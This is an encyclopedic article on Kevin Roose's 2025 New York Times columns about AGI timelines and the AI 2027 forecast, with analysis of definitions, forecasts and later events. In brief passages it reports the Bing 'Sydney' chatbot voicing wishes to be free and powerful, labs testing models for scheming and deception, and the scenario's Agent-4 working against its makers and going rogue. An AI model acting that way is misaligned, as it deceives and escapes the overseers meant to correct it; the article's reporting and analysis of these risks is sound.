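# Kevin Roose's New York Times columns on AGI timelines and the AI 2027 forecast

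## Kevin Roose and the debate over when AGI will arrive

Kevin Roose is an American journalist who wrote a technology column for The New York Times from 2017 to 2026. In March and April 2025, he published two columns on how soon artificial intelligence might match or pass human ability. In the first, he predicted that AI companies would probably claim in 2026 or 2027 to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. In the second, he reported on AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might pass human ability by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

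AI companies, academic researchers and journalists had been arguing for years about when AGI would arrive and, often, about what would count as AGI.

### A columnist in the newsroom

Roose joined the Times in 2011 as a reporter for DealBook, its Wall Street desk, then left for New York magazine and later the television company Fusion. He came back in June 2017, when the business editor, Ellen Pollock, announced him in a memo as a columnist for Biz Day, the business section. *Roose joining New York Times as biz columnist* (Roush, 2017) reproduces the memo.

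The section matters because the Times runs its news and opinion departments separately, and a "columnist" may work for either. Farhad Manjoo, another of the paper's technology columnists, moved to Opinion in 2018, crossing what Hmm Daily (2018) called "the wall that separates the news and opinion departments". Roose stayed on the news side but was free to give his own opinions. His column, "The Shift", appeared in the business pages, and Pollock's memo leaves little doubt that he worked for the newsroom.

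In October 2022, Roose and Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, launched Hard Fork, a weekly Times podcast. ChatGPT came out a few weeks later. Roose recalled in *Leaving The Times* that the two soon decided to cover AI almost exclusively. By June 2026 they had interviewed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic twice each, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind three times. So Roose heard the case for early AGI directly from the people trying to build it, who knew the technology well and had a commercial interest in how others saw it.

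### How Roose came to the subject

Roose made his first long argument about the pace of AI before ChatGPT was released. DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that turns written descriptions into pictures, prompted *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting*, published on 24 August 2022. Roose also cited AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that had predicted the structures of nearly all of the 200 million proteins known to science, and GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant with more than a million sign-ups. He reported that Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had raised her estimate of the chance that "transformational" AI would emerge by 2036 from 15 percent in 2020 to 35 percent in 2022. The term meant AI able to cause economic changes as large as the loss of most white-collar knowledge jobs.

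Roose did not adopt her number. "I'm not asking you to take a side in this debate," he wrote, and he gave space to sceptics who thought AGI was decades off. He asked politicians to learn how the systems worked and companies to be franker about the risks. He also wanted journalists to give up comparisons with killer robots from films, which he admitted making himself. Dave Karpf, a scholar of internet politics, replied the same day that talk about AI had got out of hand, though he accepted that the breakthroughs in language models were real.

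Six months later, on 14 February 2023, Roose spent two hours with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, which Microsoft had added to its Bing search engine and opened to a small group of testers. He brought up Carl Jung's notion of a "shadow self", the part of the psyche where people hide their darkest desires, and pressed the chatbot to describe its own. It generated text about wanting to be free, powerful and alive. Later it gave its name as Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, and kept generating declarations of love for Roose even when he tried to change the subject.

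In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), Roose wrote that the model was guessing at likely words and that his own questions might have pushed it towards unhinged answers. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that the length of the chat might have contributed too. After the chat, Roose no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with such models. He now feared that they would learn to influence people, "sometimes persuading them to act in destructive and harmful ways". Within days, as Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune, Microsoft and OpenAI were trying to reassure the public. The episode is poor evidence about how near AGI was, since a model can behave strangely without being very capable, but it helps to explain why Roose began to treat the behaviour of AI systems as a serious subject.

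Roose first wrote about Kokotajlo in June 2024, in an article about nine current and former OpenAI employees who accused the company of recklessness and secrecy. The Japan Times (2024) and the NZ Herald reprinted the article. The group published an open letter asking AI companies for more transparency and for protection of whistleblowers. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and the company had asked him to forecast AI progress. In an earlier job he had predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050. By the time he spoke to Roose, he saw a 50 percent chance that it would arrive by 2027 and a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

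Kokotajlo had resigned that April, telling his team he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". He also refused to sign the company's exit papers, which barred departing staff from criticising it, and so risked losing shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI told Roose that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate. It also said it would remove the clause from its standard papers and had never taken shares back. Microsoft disputed Kokotajlo's claim that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI.

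Kokotajlo was prepared to lose a fortune in shares to criticise an AI company, which suggests that his forecast is sincere, though it could still be wrong. His sincerity matters because people often suspect that early dates for AGI serve the companies selling AI. Roose already knew him as a source when writing about AI 2027 ten months later.

### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

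In his March 2025 column, *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*, Roose wrote that AGI is usually defined as a general-purpose system that can handle "almost all cognitive tasks" that people can. Nine months earlier, in the OpenAI story, he had called it a program "capable of doing anything a human can". A system with no body could meet the March definition but would fail the earlier one, which includes physical tasks such as fixing a tap.

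The companies' definitions vary as well. Time reported in January 2025 that OpenAI has historically defined AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". An AI that drafted contracts as well as a competent lawyer would satisfy Roose's wording on that task, but OpenAI's requires it to outperform humans. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, a system reportedly counted as AGI if it could generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and offered a looser description, a system that tackles increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields.

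There is no agreed test for whether AGI has arrived. The technology critic Max Read objected to the term for this reason in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025), and also to the idea of a single moment when everybody agrees that it has. His objection matters for scoring predictions, because two people can look at the same system in 2027 and disagree in good faith about whether the forecast came true.

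Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a more advanced stage than AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the idea widely known, defines it as an intellect that far exceeds human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". AI 2027 uses the term similarly, for AI that is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

A separate dispute, important to the two columns, is how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence. AI research is cognitive work, and an AI that can do it could help design a better AI, which would do the research faster and design a better one still. People call the resulting rapid rise in ability an *intelligence explosion*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, built his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* around this loop. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About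 the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he found AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027 and expected superintelligence soon after, once AGI had automated the development of AI.

Altman expected slower progress after AGI. In December 2024 he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", with a "long continuation" between it and superintelligence. So a reader can accept an early date for AGI and still reject most of what AI 2027 describes, because the scenario depends on AI rapidly accelerating AI research.

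### Timelines, modes and medians

A *timeline*, in this debate, is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a given level. A short one puts it within a few years. Most careful forecasters spread their estimate over many dates, and trouble starts when someone else reduces the spread to a single year. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster holds the following view:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
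|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 10% | 36% |
| 2029 | 8% | 44% |
| 2030 | 6% | 50% |
| Later, or never | 50%, spread thinly over many years | |

The most likely single year for AGI in this forecast is 2027, which statisticians call the *mode*. The *median*, the date by which the forecaster gives even odds that AGI will have arrived, is the end of 2030. The median is later than the mode because AGI cannot arrive before the present but could be delayed for a very long time. A newspaper could truthfully report that this person thinks 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, even though they also think there is a 74 percent chance that 2027 will end without it. An uneventful 2027 would therefore be little evidence against the forecast.

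In June 2024, Kokotajlo gave even odds of AGI by 2027, making that year his median. Cotra gave a 35 percent chance by 2036 for a milestone that overlaps with AGI but isn't identical to it, which implies a median later than 2036. Time cited the largest survey of AI researchers as of January 2025, in which more than 2,700 participants collectively gave a 10 percent chance that AI could outperform humans on most tasks by 2027 if science continued without interruption.

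### The mood in early 2025

The heads of the main laboratories were far more confident than that. In January 2025 Hassabis called AGI "probably a handful of years away", defining it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans. Amodei said at Davos that he was "relatively confident" of seeing models within two or three years that would gradually become better than people at almost everything. Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI", and reportedly told Donald Trump shortly before the inauguration that the industry would deliver it during his new term. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) collected these remarks in February. That month Anthropic published a statement on the Paris AI summit in which Amodei predicted AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later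 than 2030.

Axios was skeptical, noting that chatbots still miscounted the letters in words and made things up, and that nobody knew whether more computing power would fix this. It also suggested that executives like to say "a few years" because the date is close enough to excite people but far enough away for them to forget the promise. The suspicion was reasonable, but Hassabis's later statements do not fit it well. In May 2026, he said AGI could be four years away or less, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). A handful of years from January 2025 and four years from May 2026 both end at about 2030, so his predicted date had stayed about the same.

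Fortune (2025) reported in April that many computer and cognitive scientists questioned whether current methods could reach AGI at all, citing Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive science at New York University. Some doubt also came from within the industry. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's AI division, thought there was too much uncertainty to say categorically whether existing hardware could support AGI, and cited the difficulty of robotics.

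Predictions that AGI would arrive soon reached a wider public in March 2025 through Ezra Klein, a Times columnist who, unlike Roose, worked in the Opinion section. Klein published an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. He said that "person after person" from the AI labs and government had been telling him that AGI was about to arrive, and that his sources expected it in two to three years. Klein asked Buchanan why, if the government believed this, it had done so little, and why hardly anybody could say what it should do beyond restricting chip exports. Buchanan replied that officials need to understand a technology before they act on it, and that they can see it coming without having a detailed plan for 2027 or 2028. He defended the chip controls as a way to buy time, and the AI Safety Institute as something the next administration could use.

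In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus agreed that AGI would matter a great deal when it came, but thought Klein had declared it imminent with "too much certainty". Roose's column appeared shortly after the interview, so the Times published the same warning twice in one month, first from its opinion side and then from its news side.

Roose left the Times in August 2026, as Roush (2026) had reported he would in *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*. That October, he published *The AGI Chronicles*, a book on the race to build AGI. He now writes for The Atlantic and hosts Machine Gods, a twice-weekly AI show, with Newton. Flynn and Fischer (2026) reported in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR for new AI show* that NPR, the American public radio network, would distribute it.

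## The March 2025 column: "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready."

Roose published the first of the two columns on 14 March 2025. Its web address has a different title, "Why I'm Feeling the A.G.I.", a play on a San Francisco catchphrase. In the subheading, he promised three arguments for why both optimists and pessimists should take progress towards AGI more seriously. He argued that people close to the technology were alarmed, that the models kept getting better, and that preparing too much was a smaller mistake than preparing too little.

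### The list of beliefs

Roose lists eight beliefs of quite different kinds before making his arguments. Ludditus' *Not everyone is dumb regarding AI. But many are* (2025), a blog post hostile to the column, reprints the list in full.

| What Roose believed | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| AI has started to surpass humans in fields such as maths, coding and medical diagnosis | Claim about 2025 |
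| One or more AI companies will claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027, possibly in 2025 | Forecast, due by the end of 2027 |
| People will argue over whether it is "real" AGI, but the arguments mostly won't matter | Forecast, then a judgment |
| Over the next decade, powerful AI will generate trillions of dollars and shift power towards the nations that control it | Forecast, due by 2035 |
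| Most people and institutions are unprepared, and no level of government has a realistic plan | Claim about 2025, partly a judgment |
| Hardened sceptics are wrong and give people a false sense of security | Judgment |
| AGI raises important questions that nobody can yet answer | Judgment |
| The time to start preparing is now | Advice |

Roose predicted that companies would *claim* to have created AGI. A company could do that without having built it, and AGI could also exist for some time before any company announced it. The forecast is easy to check because a claim is made publicly on a particular day, and nobody needs a test for AGI to notice it. However, a company can make the forecast come true whenever it chooses to make the claim.

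Boys Who Cried AI, a website that tracks AI predictions, lists the column as a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2026. The column's list of beliefs doesn't include that forecast, but Roose contributed to the confusion by writing later that people should start preparing even if AGI came "a decade later than I expect — in 2036, rather than 2026". So he did expect AGI itself in about 2026, and that bolder forecast should be scored separately.

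### What the insiders believed

Roose supported his first argument with testimony. He wrote that every week he met engineers and entrepreneurs who told him that world-shaking change was imminent. He cited Amodei, who expected AI systems "much smarter than humans at almost everything". He also noted that AI companies were studying whether their models could scheme and deceive, because they expected the models to become more capable and autonomous.

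Roose raised the objection that AI executives profit from hype about AGI. He answered that people without that interest agreed with them. He named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field, and Ben Buchanan, the former Biden adviser whom Klein had interviewed. He thought enough credible people with short timelines would remain even if readers ignored everyone with a stake in the outcome.

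Insiders' predictions are good evidence about when AGI will arrive only if insiders know something about the date that outsiders don't. They do know more about the next few months, because they use models that their companies have not yet released. But it is harder to predict whether current methods will keep working for several more years, and insiders are guessing about that too. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to take a job at an AI company or move to San Francisco, so Roose would have heard every week that AGI was close, whether or not it was.

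The independent experts' testimony helps address concerns about financial interest, but it does less to establish when AGI will arrive. Hinton and Bengio were drawing largely on the same research results as the companies, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Other people drew different conclusions from those results. Roose acknowledged that some experts doubted AGI was imminent, but he didn't tell readers how common that doubt was. The testimony adequately supports his conclusion that people should take short timelines seriously, but it is much weaker support for 2026 as the expected date.

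### Whether the models would keep improving

Roose found the progress of the models as persuasive as expert opinion. He recalled that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the leading models struggled with basic arithmetic and often made up facts. By early 2025, specialised models were reaching medal standard on International Math Olympiad problems, and general-purpose models had become so good at existing tests that researchers had to write harder ones. Models still made factual errors, but less often.

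He gave two causes. Companies had built bigger models and trained them on more data with more computing power. They had also developed "reasoning" models, such as OpenAI's o1 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which generate intermediate steps before answering. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. His example was AIME 2024, a very hard mathematics competition. GPT-4o, a standard OpenAI model, scored 9 percent on it, and o1, released several months later, scored 74 percent.

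The jump is real, but large gains are unusually likely in maths competitions. Every AIME problem has a single correct answer, so a computer can mark thousands of attempts and reward the right ones. Most office work has no answer key, and it may take months to find out whether a piece of advice was good. To extrapolate from AIME to "almost all cognitive tasks", Roose needed evidence that the improvement was spreading to ordinary work.

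Roose wrote that Klein had judged the reports from ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to be "at least the median" of what human researchers had produced for him. Software engineers told Roose that AI now did most of their coding and that they increasingly supervised it. Jared Friedman, a partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator, said that a quarter of its current start-ups were using AI to write nearly all their code, with AI building 95 percent of the product.

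Friedman's figure measures how much of the code AI produced, not how well the code worked or how much human effort went into deciding what to build. One reader, who worked at a large technology company in Vancouver, replied in the comments that AI helped with productivity but couldn't build complex systems. Ludditus added the story of a man who announced on 15 March that he had built his software business with AI and no handwritten code. Within two days, people were bypassing his subscription charge and filling his database with junk. By 20 March he was shutting the app down.

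Another reader compared AGI to driverless cars, whose quick early progress had run into unexpected obstacles. This is a fair worry about any argument from a trend. In March 2025, Roose could only answer that he found it implausible that regular users would think the models had plateaued.

Later evidence supports him. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects on which judges find the AI's result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, about sixteen times as much. The projects are whole pieces of paid work, so this result is much closer to what Roose was talking about than a score in a maths competition.

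The index also covers much less than "almost all cognitive tasks". It includes only work that a client can describe in a brief and send to a stranger, which leaves out managing a team or learning a job over several years. But it is stricter than Roose's definition in another way, because hardly anyone could do professional work in every trade that freelancers practice. An AI that fails most of the projects may still do more of them well than any single person could. Roose wrote of tasks "a human can do" and didn't specify whether he meant an ordinary person or the right expert for each task.

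### The cost of preparing too early

Roose accepted that he might be wrong about the date, but he thought society should still follow most of the advice he had heard about preparing for AGI. Governments could modernise the energy supply, strengthen cybersecurity, approve AI-designed drugs faster and write rules against the most serious harms from AI. Schools could teach children how AI works, and put social and emotional development ahead of technical skills that might soon be obsolete.

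This is a simple decision under uncertainty. AGI either comes soon or it doesn't, and a society either prepares now or waits. Suppose that AGI would do 100 units of harm to a society that had waited and 80 units to one that had prepared, and that preparation costs 1 unit. The numbers are invented, but they show how the argument works. The total costs are then as follows:

| | AGI comes soon | AGI does not come soon |
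|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 81 | 1 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that AGI comes soon. The expected loss from preparing is 81*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 80*p*, and the expected loss from waiting is 100*p*. Preparing has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than 1/20, or 5 percent. Somebody who rejected Roose's forecast and put the chance at only 10 percent should still prepare, because the expected loss would be 9 units instead of 10.

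The answer depends heavily on the cost of preparation. If preparation cost 5 units, *p* would have to be above 25 percent, and the person who put it at 10 percent should wait. In general, a measure is worth taking when its cost is less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of AGI. Roose's argument therefore requires preparation to be both low-cost and effective, and nobody knows how effective it would be.

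His proposals address the cost of preparing. If stronger cybersecurity would save at least as much as it costs even without AGI, it is the better choice whatever the value of *p*. But a sensible government would want it anyway, so it gives little reason to think about AGI. The choice is harder for expensive measures that help only if AGI comes, such as retraining millions of people whose jobs might turn out to be safe, or holding back a useful technology. Whether those are worthwhile depends heavily on the probability of AGI, and a general preference for preparing too much doesn't settle it.

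Roose's remark about 2036 is true of some measures but not others. If everyone knew that AGI would arrive in 2036, a government could put off a five-year project until 2031, and would probably do it better after seeing how AI had developed. Detailed rules for the chatbots of 2025 might be useless by 2036. But building power lines or negotiating a treaty can take most of a decade, so that work would have to begin early. Nobody knows the date, however. A person who thinks 2036 is the most likely year may still see a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2027, and given the costs in the table, that chance is enough to justify starting now.

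### The "AGI era"

Less than eighteen months after the column, OpenAI said roughly what Roose had predicted. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company said the model likely marked the onset of AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the end of the press briefing.

Brockman was more careful in the rest of the briefing. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer had any contractual effect and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman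 says AGI has arrived*, took him to mean that Astra qualified as AGI, but 720 The Voice's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (2026) noted a few days later that OpenAI had not confirmed it.

When Roose wrote his column, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft attached legal and financial consequences to AGI, so the company had a reason to be careful with the word. By September 2026 it could use the word much more freely, so its use of the word was weaker evidence that the technology had changed.

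Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, declaring that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, and he was probably trying to sell GPUs, as the headline suggests. His statement doesn't count towards Roose's forecast, because Roose was predicting what companies would say about their own systems.

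OpenAI's statements fulfill Roose's forecast, and they came within the years he named. A strict scorer could wait for a formal declaration and leave the forecast open until the end of 2027, but a company that tells reporters its new model probably marks the onset of AGI has made the claim in the ordinary sense.

The bolder forecast, that AGI would exist in about 2026, has done less well. Anthropic's November 2026 results put GPT-6 Astra at about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index, and even Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3 percent is less than half. Freelance projects are only part of the economy, but a model that matches professionals on a fifth of them is a long way from outperforming people at most work, which is OpenAI's standard for AGI.

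### The quarrel over definitions

Roose was plainly right that people would argue about what counts as AGI. The arguments began well before the Astra launch, and some of those who said AGI had arrived had no commercial reason to say so. In January 2026 the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan, in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, dated its arrival to 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 beat specialised models at a wide range of language tasks. Sloan thought the important word was "general", and that the models had become general. He also thought AI companies were reluctant to say so, perhaps because more should have changed by then, or because they can raise money more easily while AGI remains a future goal. His impression of their reluctance suggests that Roose's forecast was less certain to come true than it looks in hindsight.

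A month later, four academics argued in *Nature* that current AI was already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They started from nearly the same definition as Roose. Philosophers responded in the comments on the Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough table of stored answers could, in principle, handle any task set through a keyboard, but nobody would call the table intelligent. Daniel Story noticed that the four had defined AGI by what humans can do, then dismissed the requirement that it have a body as a bias towards humans.

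OpenAI's launch did not settle the matter. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported the responses of Australian specialists. Siegler concluded that people would never agree on a definition and that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. In October, the radio station KQED introduced its interview with Roose, *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* (2026), by saying that AGI could write its own recipe, draft a contract autonomously and drive the car.

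Roose had also predicted that these debates "mostly won't matter", because humans would be losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence whatever anyone called it. This seems right about Maudlin's objection. An accountant who loses her job to an AI system is out of work whether or not the system is really intelligent. But some of the people who deny that AGI has arrived mean that AI still can't do most of the work people do, and that disagreement matters a great deal. A government that expects AI to do a fifth of freelance projects should prepare differently from one that expects it to do nearly all of them.

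### Preparation, and what Roose said next

Governments had done only a little by the time of the Astra launch. Constantin reported that the American review Brockman cited was voluntary and expressly included no power to approve a model in advance, and that Europe had no check before release. Roose's complaint that no government had a realistic plan was still largely fair.

By late 2026, public indifference was less of a problem. Roose discussed the year with David Remnick, the editor of The New Yorker, in a radio programme broadcast on 20 November 2026. WNYC's programme description, *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*, says that opposition to data centres became a key issue in the midterm elections and that people constantly discussed job losses and even human extinction.

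By then Roose was writing about a more distant goal than the one in his column, as the subtitle of *The AGI Chronicles* shows: *The Inside Story of the Race to Create an Artificial Superintelligence*. He had also worried about how AI behaves since his night with Sydney, and he still did. "We are faced with very intelligent, charming sociopaths," he said of AI in CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, an interview about the book published on 1 October.

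## The April 2025 column on the AI 2027 scenario

"This A.I. Forecast Predicts Storms Ahead" came out about three weeks after Roose's March column, in the same week that the AI Futures Project released AI 2027. AI 2027 was much more specific than Roose's own forecast. He had visited Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland at their small office in Berkeley, where they explained what they expected to happen and when. The Star in Malaysia reprinted the column in full.

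### Who wrote AI 2027, and how

The scenario has five authors, led by Kokotajlo. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting competition run by the American think tank RAND. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, which advises politicians, and Romeo Dean was a computer science student at Harvard. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, turned their forecast into a story.

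Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say in *AI 2027* that they wrote the period up to mid-2025, then wrote what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis in assigned roles, and took comments from more than 100 readers.

Writing the events in order forces a forecaster to explain how each one leads to the next, but every added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Lifland accepted this trade-off in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying that vaguer claims are more likely to be true but that working things out in detail is valuable. So it would be unfair to judge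 AI 2027 by whether everything in it happens, and its dates and causal mechanism are better tests.

### Four milestones on a whiteboard

Kokotajlo wrote "SC > SAR > SIAR > ASI" on a whiteboard for Roose. The dates he gave match the published scenario closely.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date given to Roose | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | Early 2027 | March 2027 |
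| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The same for all the cognitive work in AI research | Mid-2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | Late 2027 or early 2028 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | A "short hop" later | December 2027 |

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that represents the leading American labs. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 writes enough code for OpenBrain to improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could without AI. The company uses Agent-1 to build Agent-2, which triples the speed, and the company's researchers start managing teams of AIs.

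In March 2027, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help find a better training method. The method is to let a model think for a long time about a hard problem, or run many copies of it, and keep the best answers, then train a new model to produce answers of that quality quickly. The process then repeats with the new model. The result is Agent-3, the superhuman coder. Agent-3 helps find algorithms that learn from much less data, and by September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human.

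To date the later milestones, the authors estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one to the next, then shortened that time according to how much AI would speed up the work. For example, if humans would need five years and AI made research ten times faster, the step would take six months. This is why the scenario gets from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in only nine months. An error in the estimated speed-up would therefore affect every date after the first.

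Roose described most of this accurately, including the point at which Agent-4 makes a year's worth of research progress every week and threatens to go rogue. But he wrote that the scenario ends in late 2027 and didn't mention that it has two endings. In October 2027 a whistleblower tells The New York Times that Agent-4 may be working against its makers. OpenBrain then either races on or slows down, and humans remain in control if it slows down. When Roose asked about good and bad outcomes, Kokotajlo could imagine ordinary life continuing near zones full of robot factories, or a future in which the sky was polluted and "the people would be dead". Readers could therefore see that Kokotajlo thought the future was open, but not that AI 2027 includes an ending in which people survive.

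### How Roose presented the forecasters

Roose told readers that some of the group's views were extreme, and repeated Kokotajlo's 70 percent estimate of catastrophe. He added that both men had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long warned about AI. These details are useful for judging a source, but they are little evidence of whether AI will be a superhuman coder by 2027, and a person could accept every date on the whiteboard and still expect things to turn out well.

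In the forecasters' favour, Roose cited "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post in which Kokotajlo had predicted the next five years of AI. Alexander reviewed its record in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo had expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He had expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, which also happened in 2022. The rise in AI propaganda that he predicted did not materialise. This is an impressive record for a post written before ChatGPT, and in two of the three errors he predicted events later than they happened. But the post covered a few years in which people did the AI research. *AI 2027* acknowledges that its own forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, when AI begins to drive its own progress.

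Ali Farhadi, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a lab in Seattle, reviewed the scenario and told Roose that the forecast "doesn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence" or in how AI was developing. Roose did not report which parts of the forecast Farhadi meant.

The forecast of a superhuman coder starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR had found that the length of the coding tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. At a steady four months, the length would double six times in two years, so an AI that could do a one-hour task in March 2025 could do a 64-hour task, or eight working days of work, by March 2027. In the scenario, AI can by then do tasks that would take a skilled person years, because the forecasters assumed that the doublings would keep speeding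 up. The measurements alone could not establish that. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, later called this a huge weakness of the method, because people disagree strongly about the speeding up and so get vastly different dates.

The authors had less evidence for the steps after the superhuman coder. In a supplement, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, they wrote that they had to use intuitive judgment because "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively". Farhadi was too harsh about the first part of the forecast, but his objection to the second part is largely right. This doesn't mean superintelligence will come later than the authors thought. Nobody has a tested method for predicting when it will arrive, and a forecast of 2045 depends on judgment too.

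### Roose's two reservations

Roose agreed that powerful AI was coming soon, but he wasn't convinced that superhuman coders would "automatically pick up the other skills" needed for general intelligence. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains these skills deliberately, using its automated coders to build exercises for the ones Agent-3 lacks, such as choosing which experiments are worth running. One exercise gives a thousand copies of the model a few hundred chips and a research problem, and scores them on how impressive their results are.

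This answer holds only if someone can score the exercise, which is difficult because research ideas, like most office work, have no answer key. "AI 2027" mentions this difficulty, then supposes that by early 2027 models will be good enough at judging such work for the training to succeed. Roose's doubt therefore narrows to whether AI can learn to judge research well enough.

His other reservation was about forecasts that assume smooth, exponential progress "with no major bottlenecks or roadblocks along the way". AI 2027 does include bottlenecks, so this isn't a fair description of it. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This makes algorithmic progress only four times faster, because coding was not the only thing slowing research down. Suppose writing code takes three-quarters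 of a research project's time and waiting for experiments takes the rest. Even if AI did the coding instantly, the project would still take a quarter of the original time, so it could go at most four times faster.

The multiplier rises to 10 by June 2027 and about 50 by September, when a shortage of computing power for experiments is the main limit. It applies only to algorithmic progress, which the authors thought made up about half of AI progress. The other half came from adding computing power, which still grows at its normal rate, so a tenfold speedup in algorithmic progress makes overall progress about five times faster.

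Alexander joked that listeners to a podcast with Kokotajlo should take a drink whenever Kokotajlo answered that his model already included the bottlenecks. Roose would have done better to ask whether the authors had made the bottlenecks large enough, though neither he nor they could have known the answer in April 2025.

### Whether readers could tell what the date meant

Roose wrote that the authors expected AI to surpass human intelligence "in the next two to three years". He also quoted Kokotajlo's prediction of AI "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". A reader would reasonably conclude that the authors thought this would probably happen by 2027 or 2028.

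Alexander gave a different impression in his launch post, explaining that Kokotajlo's median for AGI, the year by which he gave it even odds, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the project. They kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Lifland, who was in the room with Roose, had a median of 2031. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about four-fifths of possible futures would be slower.

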